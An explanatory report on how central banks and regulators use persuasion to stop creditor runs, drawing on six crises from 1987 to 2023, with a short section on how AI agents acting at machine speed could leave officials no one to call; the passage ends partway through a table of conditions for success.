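# Preserving room for human coordination when autonomous agents act faster than authorities

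## Why would firms in a crisis need an official to ask them to wait?

In financial policy, persuasion (called moral suasion in older writing) is an official's request that firms act in a certain way, backed by standing and relationships rather than a legal order. The officials work for central banks, financial regulators and finance ministries, together called the authorities. They usually make the request when a firm or a market is in trouble. They may ask lenders to leave their loans in place, or to attend a meeting that night with someone who can commit money. Persuasion has limited the damage in several crises, often through a few days of calls and meetings. Firms have begun to use artificial intelligence in the same decisions, and some of these systems can act in seconds or minutes.

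Even professional lenders may fail to wait when waiting is in their interest, because of the way financial firms borrow. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw on any day and puts the money into mortgages that last twenty years or more. *Financial Intermediation and the Economy* (2022), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, explains that savers seldom all need cash at once, so the bank can invest most of their money for the long term, at a better return, and still pay those who withdraw. But if many withdraw together, the bank must sell long-term assets early and for less. This can cause a run, a rush to withdraw money or sell because each holder fears that others will do so first.

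### Ten lenders and one firm

Suppose a firm has borrowed 10 from each of ten lenders. Its assets will bring in 110 if it holds them, but only 70 if it has to sell them in a hurry. If all ten lenders wait, each gets 10 back and the owners keep the remaining 10. If all ten demand their money today, the firm sells everything for 70, pays the first seven in the queue and has nothing for the last three. The same assets bring in 40 less because the lenders hurried, and the lenders bear 30 of that loss and the owners 10.

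The cases in between show why no firm can safely wait alone. Suppose the firm can sell its assets piece by piece, always at the price of a hurried sale. To raise 10, it must sell a seventh of its assets, which would have brought in almost 16 if it had kept them.

| Lenders who leave early | What the remaining assets will bring in | Owed to those who stay | Each who stays receives |
|---|---|---|---|
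| 0 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 94.3 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 78.6 | 80 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 47.1 | 60 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 15.7 | 40 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The firm can survive one lender leaving early. A second departure makes it slightly insolvent, and each one after that leaves less for the lenders who are still waiting. So a lender who expects two of the other nine to leave should leave too, even if they are sure the assets are worth 110.

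The example is too harsh in one respect, because it pays no interest and so a lender who leaves early gives nothing up. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through a version with a reward for waiting. A hundred depositors put in 1 each, and 25 of them will turn out to need their money early. The bank pays 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and 1.813 to anyone who waits. If only those 25 withdraw, the bank can keep both promises, and the other 75 do better by staying. But a patient depositor who expects more than about 56 of the hundred to withdraw does better to join them, and the bank then runs out of money before it has fully paid the 79th. The reward for waiting moves the tipping point a long way but does not remove it. Staying and running are both what economists call equilibria, meaning that each is the sensible choice for a patient depositor who expects the other patient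 depositors to do the same.

Depositors move from one to the other when nearly all of them see something and believe the others see it too. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that a bank is doing badly. The story could start a run even if many depositors knew it was inaccurate, because they might expect others to act on it.

This is also why publishing better information does little to solve the problem. In *Coordination risk and the price of debt*, Morris and Shin (2001) studied creditors who each have their own information about a struggling borrower, and concluded that giving the market more information does not generally help. Their model also implies that a crisis can arrive very quickly as the borrower's condition worsens, which matters for anyone hoping to intervene.

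Loans fall due on different days, so lenders do not all choose at the same moment. He and Xiong (2009), in *Dynamic Debt Runs*, show how this can make a run more likely. A lender whose loan matures today must decide whether to lend again, and will then be locked in while other loans mature. If the next lenders look likely to leave, today's lender wants a bigger safety margin before agreeing to stay. Those lenders reason the same way about the ones after them, so each demands a margin well above what it would want if it were the firm's only lender. In this model, even a firm that could repay everyone today by selling its assets in a hurry may suffer a run, because those assets might be worth less by the time the next loans fall due. He and Xiong had in mind the second half of 2007, when lenders in the American market for asset-backed commercial paper (short-term debt secured on pools of loans)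 let about $400 billion of it lapse, a third of the total.

Shleifer and Vishny (2011), in *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics*, define a fire sale as a forced sale at a dislocated price. A hurried sale can bring in 70 for something worth 110 because the buyers who would pay most are usually firms in the same business, and Shleifer and Vishny observe that these typically have debt troubles of their own and cannot bid. The assets go to someone who values them less. Other firms that hold similar assets must then mark them down, which gives their lenders a reason to worry. Sellers in a falling market are therefore in much the same position as the ten lenders. Each would be better off if all held back, but a seller who holds back alone gets the worst price. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, according to Danielsson's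 (2026) lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, while Credit Suisse and Nomura were slowest and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion.

### What a request can change

Now suppose an official telephones all ten lenders, asks each to leave the loan in place for three months, and tells each that the other nine are getting the same call. The official adds no money and forces no one. But if the lenders believe the request will hold, their expectations about one another change, and those expectations were the whole problem in this example. The lenders don't need to believe that everyone will comply, because each can stay without loss if no more than one of the others leaves.

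A standstill is an agreement among creditors not to demand repayment for a time. For some years the Bank of England encouraged this practice for companies in difficulty. In *The London Approach*, a 1992 speech, Pen Kent, then the Bank's director for finance and industry, explained that a company's banks kept their lending in place, shared reliable information about the company, and decided together whether to support it.

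Lenders sometimes arrange a pause among themselves, but Kent's account suggests why this is hard. A large company might owe money to twenty or thirty banks with very different amounts at stake. Any one of them might be difficult on purpose, hoping the others would take over its loan to get it out of the way. A lender that proposes a pause also has its own interests to protect, and the others may well wonder whether it plans to get its money out first. The central bank was not a creditor in these cases, so it could act as what Kent later called an "honest broker".

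Not every creditor wants the borrower to survive, and an appeal to the common interest does little to persuade those who don't. A lender with good security may do well enough from a quick sale. *Debt Workouts for Corporates, Banks and Countries* (Clementi, 2001), a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the newer problem that a bank may prefer default to an uncertain rescue if it has insured itself against the default through a contract called a credit derivative.

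A request to wait cannot fix insolvency. Suppose a firm owes its ten lenders 100, but its assets are worth only 70 however long the lenders wait. Waiting can then change only who bears the loss of 30. If the lenders share it equally, each gets 7, whereas in a run the first seven get 10 and the other three get nothing. An official who persuades a lender near the front of the queue to wait therefore costs that lender 3. In explaining the prize-winning research, the World Economic Forum (2022) likewise says that an announcement is likely to be enough to end a panic, but that resolving insolvency takes money.

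In practice officials often cannot tell which case they are in. He and Xiong's model helps to explain why: doubts about a firm's assets and fear of what other lenders will do feed each other. The London Approach used the standstill to give independent accountants time to examine the books. Clementi warned that there may be little time for such an assessment with a bank or other financial firm. An official may therefore have to ask firms to wait before knowing whether waiting will help.

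### Lending, legal orders and standing rules

Authorities have three other tools, and each would also work on the ten lenders. First, a central bank could lend the firm 100 against its assets, so that it could pay everyone without selling anything. A central bank that does this for sound firms that cannot raise cash elsewhere is called a lender of last resort. Second, an authority with the legal power could freeze withdrawals or take control of the firm. Third, a rule written in advance could remove the reason to run. Deposit insurance is the best-known example, because depositors who are sure to get their money back don't need to withdraw it early. Bankruptcy law is another, because it stops creditors from seizing assets one by one.

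Officials use persuasion where these tools fall short. Lending puts public money at risk, and Clementi noted that supporting a firm that proves insolvent weakens discipline on all the others, because firms and their creditors learn to expect rescue (moral hazard). Legal orders reach only some firms. The Bank of England's *Operational guide to transfer resolution* lists banks, building societies and certain investment firms, and the Bank may use its powers only when such a firm is failing or likely to fail and meets further tests in the Banking Act 2009. A hedge fund or a manufacturer is not on that list, and a sound bank with nervous lenders may not meet the tests. Ordinary companies can enter formal insolvency, but this can destroy the business it is supposed to protect. Kent pointed out that publicity around a receivership, in which a lender appoints an outsider to recover its money, could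 badly damage a company's ability to trade.

Standing rules are the fastest of the tools once they exist, but someone has to foresee the trouble. Deposit insurance did nothing for the commercial paper market of 2007, because the lenders there were not depositors. World Commerce Review's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* argues that in the worst crises officials do not know their exact objectives beforehand, and that if they had, the right laws would have been in place and the crisis would probably not have happened. Even a simple rule can be hard to set. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences asks at what point a bank should freeze withdrawals if it does not know how many customers truly need their money, and there is no clear answer.

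So officials tend to use persuasion when the law does not reach the firm, when lending would cost too much, or when either would take longer than the firm has. They make two kinds of request. The first is to hold back, for example by not calling in a loan or not selling into a falling market. Each firm can comply by doing nothing, and the others may not find out that one of them has cheated until the money has gone. The second is to act together, with each firm taking a step that makes sense only if others take it too. In September 1998, fourteen banks and brokerage firms put $3.6 billion into the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management after talks at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed lent nothing itself, according to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*. For this second kind of request, firms have to bargain over who pays what, and the people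 at the talks need the authority to agree.

### When a firm delegates the decision

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as moving money or placing orders, under authority delegated by a firm or person. Automatic trading is much older than AI agents, and Danielsson counts program trading among the causes of the stock market crash of October 1987. But a fixed trading program follows conditions that its programmers wrote down. If the instruction is to sell when the price falls by 5 per cent, anyone who reads the code can predict that the program will do so. An AI agent starts from a goal, such as keeping the firm able to pay its debts at the lowest cost. It uses prices, news and messages to work out what to do, including in situations that nobody described to it, so its owner may not be able to predict what it will do.

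How far an agent can act depends less on its model than on what the firm connects the model to. Danielsson makes this point about a cyber-attack by AI models in July 2026, in which the autonomy came from the tools, data and permissions around the models. The same model might draft a memo for a bank's treasurer or, with access to the payment system, withdraw the bank's money from a borrower. Danielsson reports that treasury departments, which manage a bank's cash and borrowing, are already among the largest users of AI in banking, though this does not establish that they let it act alone. An official would want to reach these departments because they decide whether to keep lending to a shaky borrower. Danielsson expects crises that used to take days or weeks to take minutes or hours.

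An official who wants ten lenders to wait has to reach ten people with the authority to agree before too many lenders have withdrawn their money. If a firm gives the decision to an AI agent, there may be no such person to reach and no time to reach them. The official can still call the treasurer, but the money may have gone an hour earlier without the treasurer knowing. The questions are how much officials could still achieve by persuasion under those conditions, and whether pauses, rules that return a decision to a person, or commitments made in advance could achieve the rest.

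## How have officials got firms to hold back or act together?

Officials have had anywhere from one night to several months to reach the people who could commit a firm's money. Six episodes between 1987 and 2023 show how they used that time, though in two of them the firm at the centre failed anyway.

### The calls after the 1987 crash

On Monday 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 20 per cent. Traders who had bet on rising prices through futures (contracts to buy or sell later at a set price) had to cover their losses in cash before trading opened on Tuesday. At the Chicago Mercantile Exchange these demands for cash, known as margin calls, were about ten times their usual size. Traders owed the cash to a clearinghouse, which stands between buyers and sellers and uses the losers' payments to pay the winners. If enough losers failed to pay, the clearinghouse could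 fail too. The San Francisco Fed's *The October ’87 Crash Ten Years Later* (1997) describes such a failure as a real possibility on the Tuesday morning.

Four banks in Chicago lent to the clearinghouse's members, who usually repaid them with money borrowed in New York. A Chicago bank that lent on Tuesday morning was therefore counting on a New York bank to lend to the same member. Both had reason to hesitate, because the fall in prices had raised doubts about almost every borrower. The San Francisco Fed points out that their hesitation itself made default more likely.

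During the 1987 market crash, Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, telephoned the large New York banks and urged them to consider the whole financial system and keep lending. *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 1987 Market Crash* (Nygaard, 2020) reports that the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, let banks know that it would help provide cash for the loans. Its staff worked overnight on a one-sentence public promise of support, which the Fed issued before the markets opened. The Fed also supplied extra funds to the banking system, and the overnight interest rate fell from above 7.5 per cent to 7 per cent or less.

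Citicorp's chairman, John Reed, said that after a call from Corrigan, the bank's loans to securities firms reached $1.4 billion on the Tuesday, compared with a normal $200 million to $400 million. The ten largest New York banks together nearly doubled their lending to securities firms that week. The clearinghouse's members had paid in full by the time the exchange opened, and by Wednesday the market had recovered 58 per cent of Monday's loss.

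The banks probably did not want to make these loans. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* quotes Ben Bernanke, then an academic economist, who reasoned in 1990 that the loans must have been a losing proposition for the banks, because otherwise the Fed would not have needed to persuade them. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, judged that the Fed's encouragement was critical. But money was also cheap to borrow when the Fed made its calls, and borrowing from the New York Fed rose by about $2 billion for that one week, so it is hard to tell how much the calls achieved on their own.

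The request was also easy to carry out, because each bank could comply by making its own loans without agreeing with the others on how to share the cost. In 1987 the officials' main pause in trading was the overnight close. American exchanges later introduced circuit breakers, which stop trading after a large fall.

### Foreign banks' loans to South Korea

Ten years later the New York Fed made similar calls about a whole country. South Korean banks had taken short-term dollar loans from foreign banks, and in late 1997 many of the lenders stopped renewing them as they fell due. In early December Korea agreed a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty. The programme raised the overnight interest rate to 25 per cent, but the currency kept falling. By the middle of the month, according to the IMF's later evaluation, its staff and the Korean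 authorities could see that high rates were damaging companies without stopping the outflow of money, and they began to look for another solution.

Officials first had to find out what the lenders were doing. Euromoney's *Background to the negotiations* describes how the New York Fed telephoned banks every day that December to ask what they were doing in Korea and what they saw other banks doing. On Monday 22 December the New York Fed's president, William McDonough, summoned the heads of the six biggest American banks, some of whom sent deputies because of the holidays. Those who came heard that Korea was losing more than $1 billion a day and had less than $6 billion of foreign currency left.

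McDonough urged the banks to maintain their credit lines. Lee explains in *Korea stares into the abyss* that the request was backed by an offer from the governments of the large industrial countries to add to the IMF's loan, provided the money did not go straight out again to repay foreign banks. The Fed called the banks again on Tuesday evening, and they agreed at a second meeting on Christmas Eve.

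American banks were not the largest lenders, however, and each group's promise depended on the others. The British banks would renew their loans until 31 March only if everyone else did. The German banks offered one extra month. At a meeting in Frankfurt on 29 December, the German central bank told them it would check their renewals daily, and Lee describes this stage as coercion. The Japanese banks had lent the most and were short of money themselves, so their position was the hardest to judge.

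William Rhodes, a Citibank banker who had led debt talks with Latin American governments in the 1980s, did most of the coordinating of these promises. Over the weekend after Christmas, he and his colleagues contacted the chairman or another top executive of each of Japan's ten largest banks. Rhodes assured them that the Japanese would not be the only ones to renew. "I put my word on the line," he said later. The Japanese banks agreed to hold until 5 January, and Rhodes could then go to the European and Canadian banks. On Monday 29 December, all the parties confirmed that they would renew, though for different periods.

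This gave the banks a few days, which they used to arrange a delay of months. The Los Angeles Times (1998) describes three steps: a stopgap over the new year, a longer extension agreed in early January, and then an exchange of the short loans for longer ones. The exchange nearly failed over JP Morgan's plan to set the interest rate by auction, which the Koreans feared would be ruinous and several European banks disliked. Thirteen banks negotiated with the Korean government in New York from 21 January, and on the evening of 28 January they settled on loans of one, two or three years. The Korean government guaranteed the loans, which paid between 2.25 and 2.75 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to one another.

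Even then, the thirteen banks held only 30 to 40 per cent of the $24 billion in loans, and some 200 other lenders had yet to accept. The terms addressed banks' fear of joining alone. The exchange would go ahead automatically if banks put in at least $20 billion, but if they put in less than $18 billion, those that had joined could vote on whether to proceed. Banks eventually exchanged just under $22 billion.

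Lending conditions had improved well before that. Banks that still renewed freely were charging 5 to 6 percentage points over the interbank rate at the new year, but little more than 3 by mid-January. The renewals were only part of the reason. Korea was also exporting more and meeting the IMF's conditions, and its promised public money was a large inducement. But these other factors could not have helped much if all the loans had fallen due on 31 December and gone unpaid.

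### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) made money from gaps between the prices of similar securities. It bought the cheaper security, sold the more expensive one, and waited for the gap to close. The gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. In August 1998 Russia defaulted, investors rushed into the safest bonds, and the gaps widened. LTCM lost 44 per cent of its value that month. By the end of August it held about $125 billion of assets on $2.3 billion of its own capital.

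Its lenders and trading partners were in the position of the ten lenders described earlier. However, Haubrich (2007) explains in *Some Lessons on the Rescue of Long-Term Capital Management* that the usual protection of bankruptcy law did not cover the fund's privately negotiated derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). A bankruptcy filing, which normally prevents a rush by creditors, would have started one by letting the other side of each contract end it and sell the collateral. Some creditors were already trying to get ahead of the others. Myron Scholes, a partner in the fund, later wrote that some firms held back collateral they owed it, while others claimed to be first in line for payment.

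The Fed had no legal authority over a hedge fund, but it regularly talked to people on Wall Street. The partners had told McDonough early in September that they were looking for new capital, and by Thursday 17 September they had not found it. On Friday the 18th, a bad day in the markets, McDonough rang the heads of eight to ten large firms to ask about conditions. All of them brought up LTCM unprompted. Goldman Sachs, which was trying to raise money for the fund, asked the partners whether it could show the Fed what it knew, and the partners decided to do so themselves.

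So on Sunday the 20th Peter Fisher, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, took a team and a Treasury official to the fund's offices in Connecticut. They found that its positions were much larger than the market imagined. The fund estimated that if it had to close, its 17 biggest trading partners would lose $2.8 billion, counting only a dozen of its trades. Fisher thought $3 billion to $5 billion was more likely. McDonough was flying to London to give a speech, because he feared that if he cancelled it, traders would conclude that a firm was about to fail.

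McDonough (1998) described the next two days to Congress almost hour by hour. Early on Tuesday 22 September, Fisher met three firms that knew the fund well: Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan. They formed three working groups and soon brought in the Swiss bank UBS. Two groups went to Connecticut to see whether firms could take over the fund's bonds or its share positions directly. The third worked on a joint investment by many firms. The Fed did not join any of the groups. By late afternoon the first two groups had concluded that their task was not feasible, which left the joint investment.

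At 7 p.m. the four firms met at the Fed to go over draft terms, and at about 8.30 p.m. a wider group of thirteen arrived. According to Region Focus (2009), the Richmond Fed's magazine, Fisher told them there was "a public interest in a collective industry option". He did not tell them how much to pay. Fleming and Liu write that the firms disagreed about how to divide the cost and could not commit such sums at a few hours' notice, so they agreed to come back at 10 the next morning. McDonough landed around midnight and spent the early hours phoning foreign central banks.

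A few minutes before the Wednesday meeting, one of the four firms told McDonough that there was another bidder. The investor Warren Buffett, with Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG, was offering $250 million for the fund and would put in a further $3.75 billion. McDonough rang one of the bidders to check, and at 10.50 a.m. he adjourned the meeting until 1 p.m. The fund had until 12.30 to answer, and the deadline passed without a deal. Some suspect that the partners expected better terms from the group waiting at the Fed. But according to a history of the fund cited by Haubrich, the problem was the wording of the offer, which was for the management company, when a separate partnership owned the portfolio.

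The talks resumed shortly after 1 p.m., and this time there was no alternative. Without an agreement that day, the fund would be unable to meet its margin calls on Thursday. *A Hedge Fund Falters* (Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998), published in the next morning's *Wall Street Journal*, described the meeting. Herbert Allison of Merrill Lynch proposed that each firm put in about $250 million in return for a share of the fund. The executives argued for a long time about whether the fund's collapse would endanger everyone. Then each said in turn what their firm would pay.

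Most offered $250 million, but some argued that they had little at stake and offered about $100 million. The total came to roughly $3 billion, about $500 million short. After a break the others pressed the holdouts and got nowhere, so the largest contributors added $50 million each. The final figures fit this account:

- Eleven firms at $250 million make $2.75 billion.
- Three smaller contributions add $325 million, for a total of just under $3.1 billion.
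- Another $50 million from each of the eleven brings it to $3.625 billion.

The agreement was reached at 5.15 p.m. according to Region Focus, or at about 6 p.m. according to Fleming and Liu. The fourteen firms received a 90 per cent stake in the fund and oversight of its managers.

Two of the sixteen firms declined to pay anything: Bear Stearns, the broker that cleared the fund's trades, and the French bank Crédit Agricole. Safehaven, a financial news site, mentions only Bear Stearns's refusal. Both firms still benefited from the calm that the other fourteen had paid for. The group had no way to make them contribute, so it could only divide their share among the firms that were willing to pay.

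A firm that put in $300 million was paying about what it might have lost without a deal. Losses of $3 billion to $5 billion spread over 17 firms would have averaged between $175 million and $295 million each, before any wider damage to the markets. Each contributor also got a stake in the fund, which had returned the whole investment by the end of 1999. The firms had good reason to want a deal, yet they had not arranged one themselves. *Perspective on Finance* (Mayer, 1998), an opinion article written two weeks later, offers part of the explanation. None of the bankers knew how much the fund owed the others, so they were surprised to see one another at the Fed.

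McDonough told Congress that no Fed official had put pressure on anyone, but he was franker in private. In the transcript of the Fed's interest-rate committee meeting on 29 September, Federal Reserve (1998), he says that the officials "stayed out of the fray" but that their presence in the room made their interest in an agreement perfectly clear. The chairman of the New York Stock Exchange was in the room too. McDonough also told his colleagues that he had put the New York Fed's name and his own reputation at risk. The Fed also supervised the commercial banks in the room, and Raghavan and Pacelle thought that this clout had helped, along with the firms' self-interest.

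By Friday 25 September the lawyers had run into trouble over the details, and the banker chairing the group asked McDonough to call the senior executives together again, or at least to attend. He refused. He told the committee that if officials sat there "glowering at people" and the talks still failed, it would become the Fed's deal. The firms finished the work themselves. Economists still dispute whether the fund's failure would have been as dangerous as McDonough believed.

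### The Lehman Brothers weekend

In September 2008 the New York Fed tried to repeat the method with Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that had large losses on property and relied on short-term borrowing. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, after another investment bank, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March, a senior Fed official reported that some investors were already asking when, not whether, Lehman would fail.

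This time the officials had a written plan, the New York Fed's confidential *Timeline* from that week. Staff would invite the firms by telephone on Friday morning and bring them together by the end of the day. Lehman's finance staff would wait in a nearby room to answer questions. On Saturday the firms would report whether they expected to succeed, and they would deliver a final written plan by noon on Sunday, before the Asian markets opened.

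The chief executives of the large Wall Street firms gathered at the New York Fed on the evening of Friday 12 September. Chris Wright Media's *Anatomy of a disaster* (2020) notes that the head of Lehman was deliberately absent, as were senior executives of Bank of America and Barclays, the two banks that might buy it. The Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, told the group, "There will be no bailout for Lehman," according to an attendee's account in CNN Money's *Three days that shook the world* (2008).

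The executives had reason to doubt this. Six months earlier, the Fed had lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns. The officials' own plan allowed for Fed lending "if necessary", and an internal draft advised them to set a maximum sum but not to tell the firms that they were willing to lend. Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, later said that any such money depended on finding a buyer. A firm that suspected the government would eventually pay had a reason to offer little, although there is no proof that any firm offered less because of this.

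The task was also harder than in 1998, when fourteen firms could save LTCM by putting in money. Lehman needed a buyer as well, and the other firms would have to finance the bad assets that the buyer refused to take. Bank of America asked the government to take about $65 billion of these assets, which CNN Money (2008) notes was more than twice the loan for Bear Stearns. Paulson said no, and Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch instead.

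That left Barclays as the remaining potential buyer. By Sunday morning the Wall Street firms had largely agreed to finance the assets that Barclays did not want, and Lehman's bankers believed they had a deal. But a buyer would have to guarantee Lehman's trades from the moment it signed, and British listing rules required Barclays to get shareholder approval first. The British regulator would not waive that requirement. ABC7 New York, reporting as events unfolded, said the US Treasury's refusal to help had driven the buyers away. Both explanations may be right, since a government guarantee until the shareholder vote would have removed the obstacle.

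In either case, the people at the meeting could no longer settle the matter among themselves. Paulson asked them to turn to protecting the markets from Lehman's failure, according to CNN Money (2008). Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1.45 a.m. on Monday. The Fed did then lend to Lehman's trading arm to keep it running for a short time. The trading arm borrowed $28 billion that day, according to Federal Reserve History's *Support for Specific Institutions*.

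### The Vienna Initiative

After Lehman failed, governments in central and eastern Europe faced a slower version of the Korean problem. Western European banks owned much of the banking system in countries such as Romania and Hungary and funded their subsidiaries there. If one parent bank withdrew its money, the country's currency might fall. Many households and firms had borrowed in euros or Swiss francs, so a fall would make their debts harder to repay and give the other parent banks a reason to leave.

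In January 2009 the banks met in Vienna with the IMF, the European Commission, public development banks, and supervisors and finance ministries from the countries where the parent banks were based and those where their subsidiaries operated. Having both groups of countries there mattered because their officials wanted different things. A government that had just rescued a bank would prefer it to lend at home, while the governments to the east needed assurance that the parent could still send money to its subsidiaries.

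The first country-level pledge took about two months. On 26 March the parents of the nine largest foreign-owned banks in Romania pledged to keep their overall lending to the country at its existing level and to keep their subsidiaries adequately capitalised. Groups of banks later made similar pledges for Serbia, Hungary, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Latvia. Governments could not enforce these pledges in court as contracts.

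As in Korea, officials offered money. Romania received an international loan package of about €20 billion, and the development banks promised up to €24.5 billion for the region's banks and businesses. The parent banks also had a lot to lose by leaving, because they had spent years building up their subsidiaries and could not sell them quickly at a good price. Lending to customers fell sharply in the crisis, but the mass withdrawal governments feared did not happen.

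### First Republic

In March 2023 large banks put money into a competitor, First Republic, a San Francisco bank with many wealthy customers. Depositors had begun to leave it after Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March following an exceptionally fast run. About two-thirds of First Republic's deposits were uninsured. Rising interest rates had also reduced the value of its low-rate mortgages, so selling them in a hurry would have revealed large losses.

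During the following week the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, discussed a private rescue with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, who helped recruit other banks. On Thursday 16 March eleven banks announced that they would deposit $30 billion. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo each put in $5 billion, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $2.5 billion each, and five others $1 billion each. They agreed to leave the money for at least 120 days, and left it uninsured to show they trusted the bank. The Treasury and the regulators welcomed the deposits in a joint statement the same day.

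Officials got all eleven banks to put money into First Republic within a few days. But the depositors were the ones running, and there were far too many of them to telephone. They could only see what the large banks had done and decide what it meant. In Korea and at LTCM, by contrast, officials had brought together the creditors whose departure would do the damage.

The large banks' $30 billion deposit did not reassure enough of First Republic's customers. On 24 April 2023, First Republic reported that deposits had fallen from $176 billion at the end of 2022 to $104 billion at the end of March. The second figure included the $30 billion, so other customers had withdrawn about $102 billion, much of it before the large banks acted. The report set off another collapse in the share price. Regulators closed the bank on 1 May and sold most of it to JPMorgan Chase, which repaid the other ten banks.

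### The six episodes compared

The time available depended mostly on when people could next demand their money. In 1987 and 2008 the markets were closed while the officials worked, and in Korea the crucial loans fell due at the end of the year. LTCM's trading partners could make new margin calls each morning, so the firms had to finish on the Wednesday. First Republic's customers could withdraw at almost any hour.

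| Episode | Type of request | Parties that had to agree | Time available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending after the crash, 1987 | Hold back from cutting credit, and lend more | About ten large New York banks and four in Chicago, each deciding alone | One night | Banks lent and the clearinghouses survived |
| South Korea, 1997–98 | Hold back from demanding repayment | Six American banks at first, then 13 lead banks and about 200 others | One week for the first renewals, five weeks for the main agreement | Banks renewed, then exchanged just under $22 billion of loans |
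| LTCM, 1998 | Act together by investing | 16 firms, of which two refused | Two days of talks, after a weekend visit to the fund | 14 firms invested $3.6 billion and the fund closed in an orderly way |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Act together by financing assets a buyer did not want | The large Wall Street firms, a buyer and the buyer's regulator | One weekend | No purchase; Lehman filed for bankruptcy |
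| Vienna Initiative, 2009 | Hold back from withdrawing funds | Nine parent banks for Romania, and other groups for four more countries | About two months to the first pledge | No mass withdrawal, though lending fell |
| First Republic, 2023 | Act together by depositing money | 11 banks, but not the depositors who were leaving | A few days | $30 billion deposited; the bank failed about six weeks later |

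## Does persuasion work, what does it need and what does it cost?

A bank that renewed its Korean loans after a call from the New York Fed might have renewed them anyway. To measure a request's effect, researchers have to compare firms that officials asked with similar firms they did not ask. This is difficult when officials ask in private. The most useful attempts come from two European episodes after 2008.

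### Home governments and their banks

During the euro-area debt crisis, investors became wary of bonds issued by Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and many people suspected these governments of pressing their domestic banks to buy them. Ongena, Popov and Van Horen tested this in *The invisible hand of the government*, using monthly data from January 2009 to September 2012 on 46 domestic and 14 foreign-owned banks in the five countries. A foreign-owned bank has less reason to please the local government because it is less likely to need that government's help.

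The test relies on the fact that the amount of government debt falling due varies greatly from month to month, because of borrowing decisions made years before. Italy had to replace €62.7 billion of bonds in September 2011 but only €15.7 billion in October. If governments were pressing domestic banks to buy their bonds, those banks should have bought more than foreign-owned ones in months when more debt fell due, but only once the country was in trouble.

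Ongena and colleagues found this pattern. In the heavy months of the crisis, domestic banks increased their holdings of home government bonds by 7.1 percentage points more than foreign-owned banks did. A domestic bank that already held €1 billion of these bonds would have bought about €71 million more in a month than a foreign-owned bank with the same holdings. Domestic banks did not buy more foreign government bonds or private securities in the same months. The pattern also did not appear among 45 banks in Germany, whose government had no trouble finding buyers.

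The method compares each bank with itself over time, so a lasting difference between domestic and foreign-owned banks cannot explain the result. But the researchers inferred the pressure from the timing of purchases and did not observe any requests. Domestic banks had their own reason to buy in a heavy month, because a failed bond sale would have raised the government's borrowing costs and then theirs, so some may have bought without being asked.

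Banks that were small or short of capital responded most strongly, as did banks the government had already rescued. State ownership and political ties made no difference. This suggests that banks were returning a favour or hoping for one, and that the government did not need formal control over them.

### The banks that signed in Vienna

Researchers know which banks made promises under the Vienna Initiative because the banks signed letters. *Taming the herd?* (2015) covers more than 350 banks in emerging Europe. Both domestic and foreign banks cut their lending sharply in the crisis, but the foreign banks that had signed were relatively stable lenders. There was no sign that they protected the countries covered by the letters at the expense of other countries.

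*The Vienna Initiative as a Signaling Mechanism* (Glocker and Url, 2025) reviews other studies, which disagree about how much the initiative achieved. One found that lending contracted despite the initiative, while another found milder declines in the countries it targeted, and both could be true. The calm did not last. According to *Vienna Initiative*, by the campaign group Bankwatch, western banks took about $35 billion out of eastern Europe in the third quarter of 2011, and the parties had to meet again in March 2012.

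The banks chose whether to sign, so the signers may already have differed from the rest. Glocker and Url studied 55 western European banks and found that those with weaker balance sheets were more likely to join. Weak banks usually cut lending more than strong ones, so this difference would make a simple comparison understate the effect of the promises. But the comparison could also overstate it, because banks with the most to lose in the region had the most reason to sign and might have stayed anyway. Signing also gave a bank access to public money, on condition that it accepted close monitoring and raised more capital where needed. The studies therefore measure the combined effect of promises, money and supervision.

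Glocker and Url also looked at how investors reacted. In the crisis, the share prices of banks that joined became more than three times as volatile as before, while volatility roughly doubled at the other banks. The initiative announced more than 80 measures between 2009 and 2016. An announcement typically reduced the joiners' excess volatility by about one percentage point, and had no clear effect on banks that were active in the region but had not joined. After January 2012, the announcements had no detectable effect on the joiners either. Investors may respond to a joint promise mainly when they are frightened, but the early announcements also included most of the important measures.

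Judging by these studies, official pressure probably changed what banks did in both episodes, but mostly among banks that needed something from the authorities. Nobody has isolated the effect of the request itself.

### Seven conditions for success

The studies and the six episodes suggest seven conditions that help persuasion to work.

| Condition | What it means | Where it held | Where it was missing |
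|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Officials can reach the firms, and the firms can agree, before too much money has gone | South Korea: the crucial loans fell due on a known date | Lehman: markets reopened before Barclays could ask its shareholders |
| Few enough decision-makers | Officials can contact everyone whose refusal could sink the plan | LTCM: 16 firms | First Republic: far too many depositors to telephone |
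| Authority to commit | The people who take part can bind their firms | LTCM, Wednesday: each executive named a sum | LTCM, Tuesday night: the firms could not commit such sums at a few hours' notice |
| A shared interest in the outcome | Each party expects to be better off if the plan works | Vienna: parent banks stood to lose subsidiaries they had spent years building | First Republic: uninsured depositors risked their money by staying and lost little by leaving |
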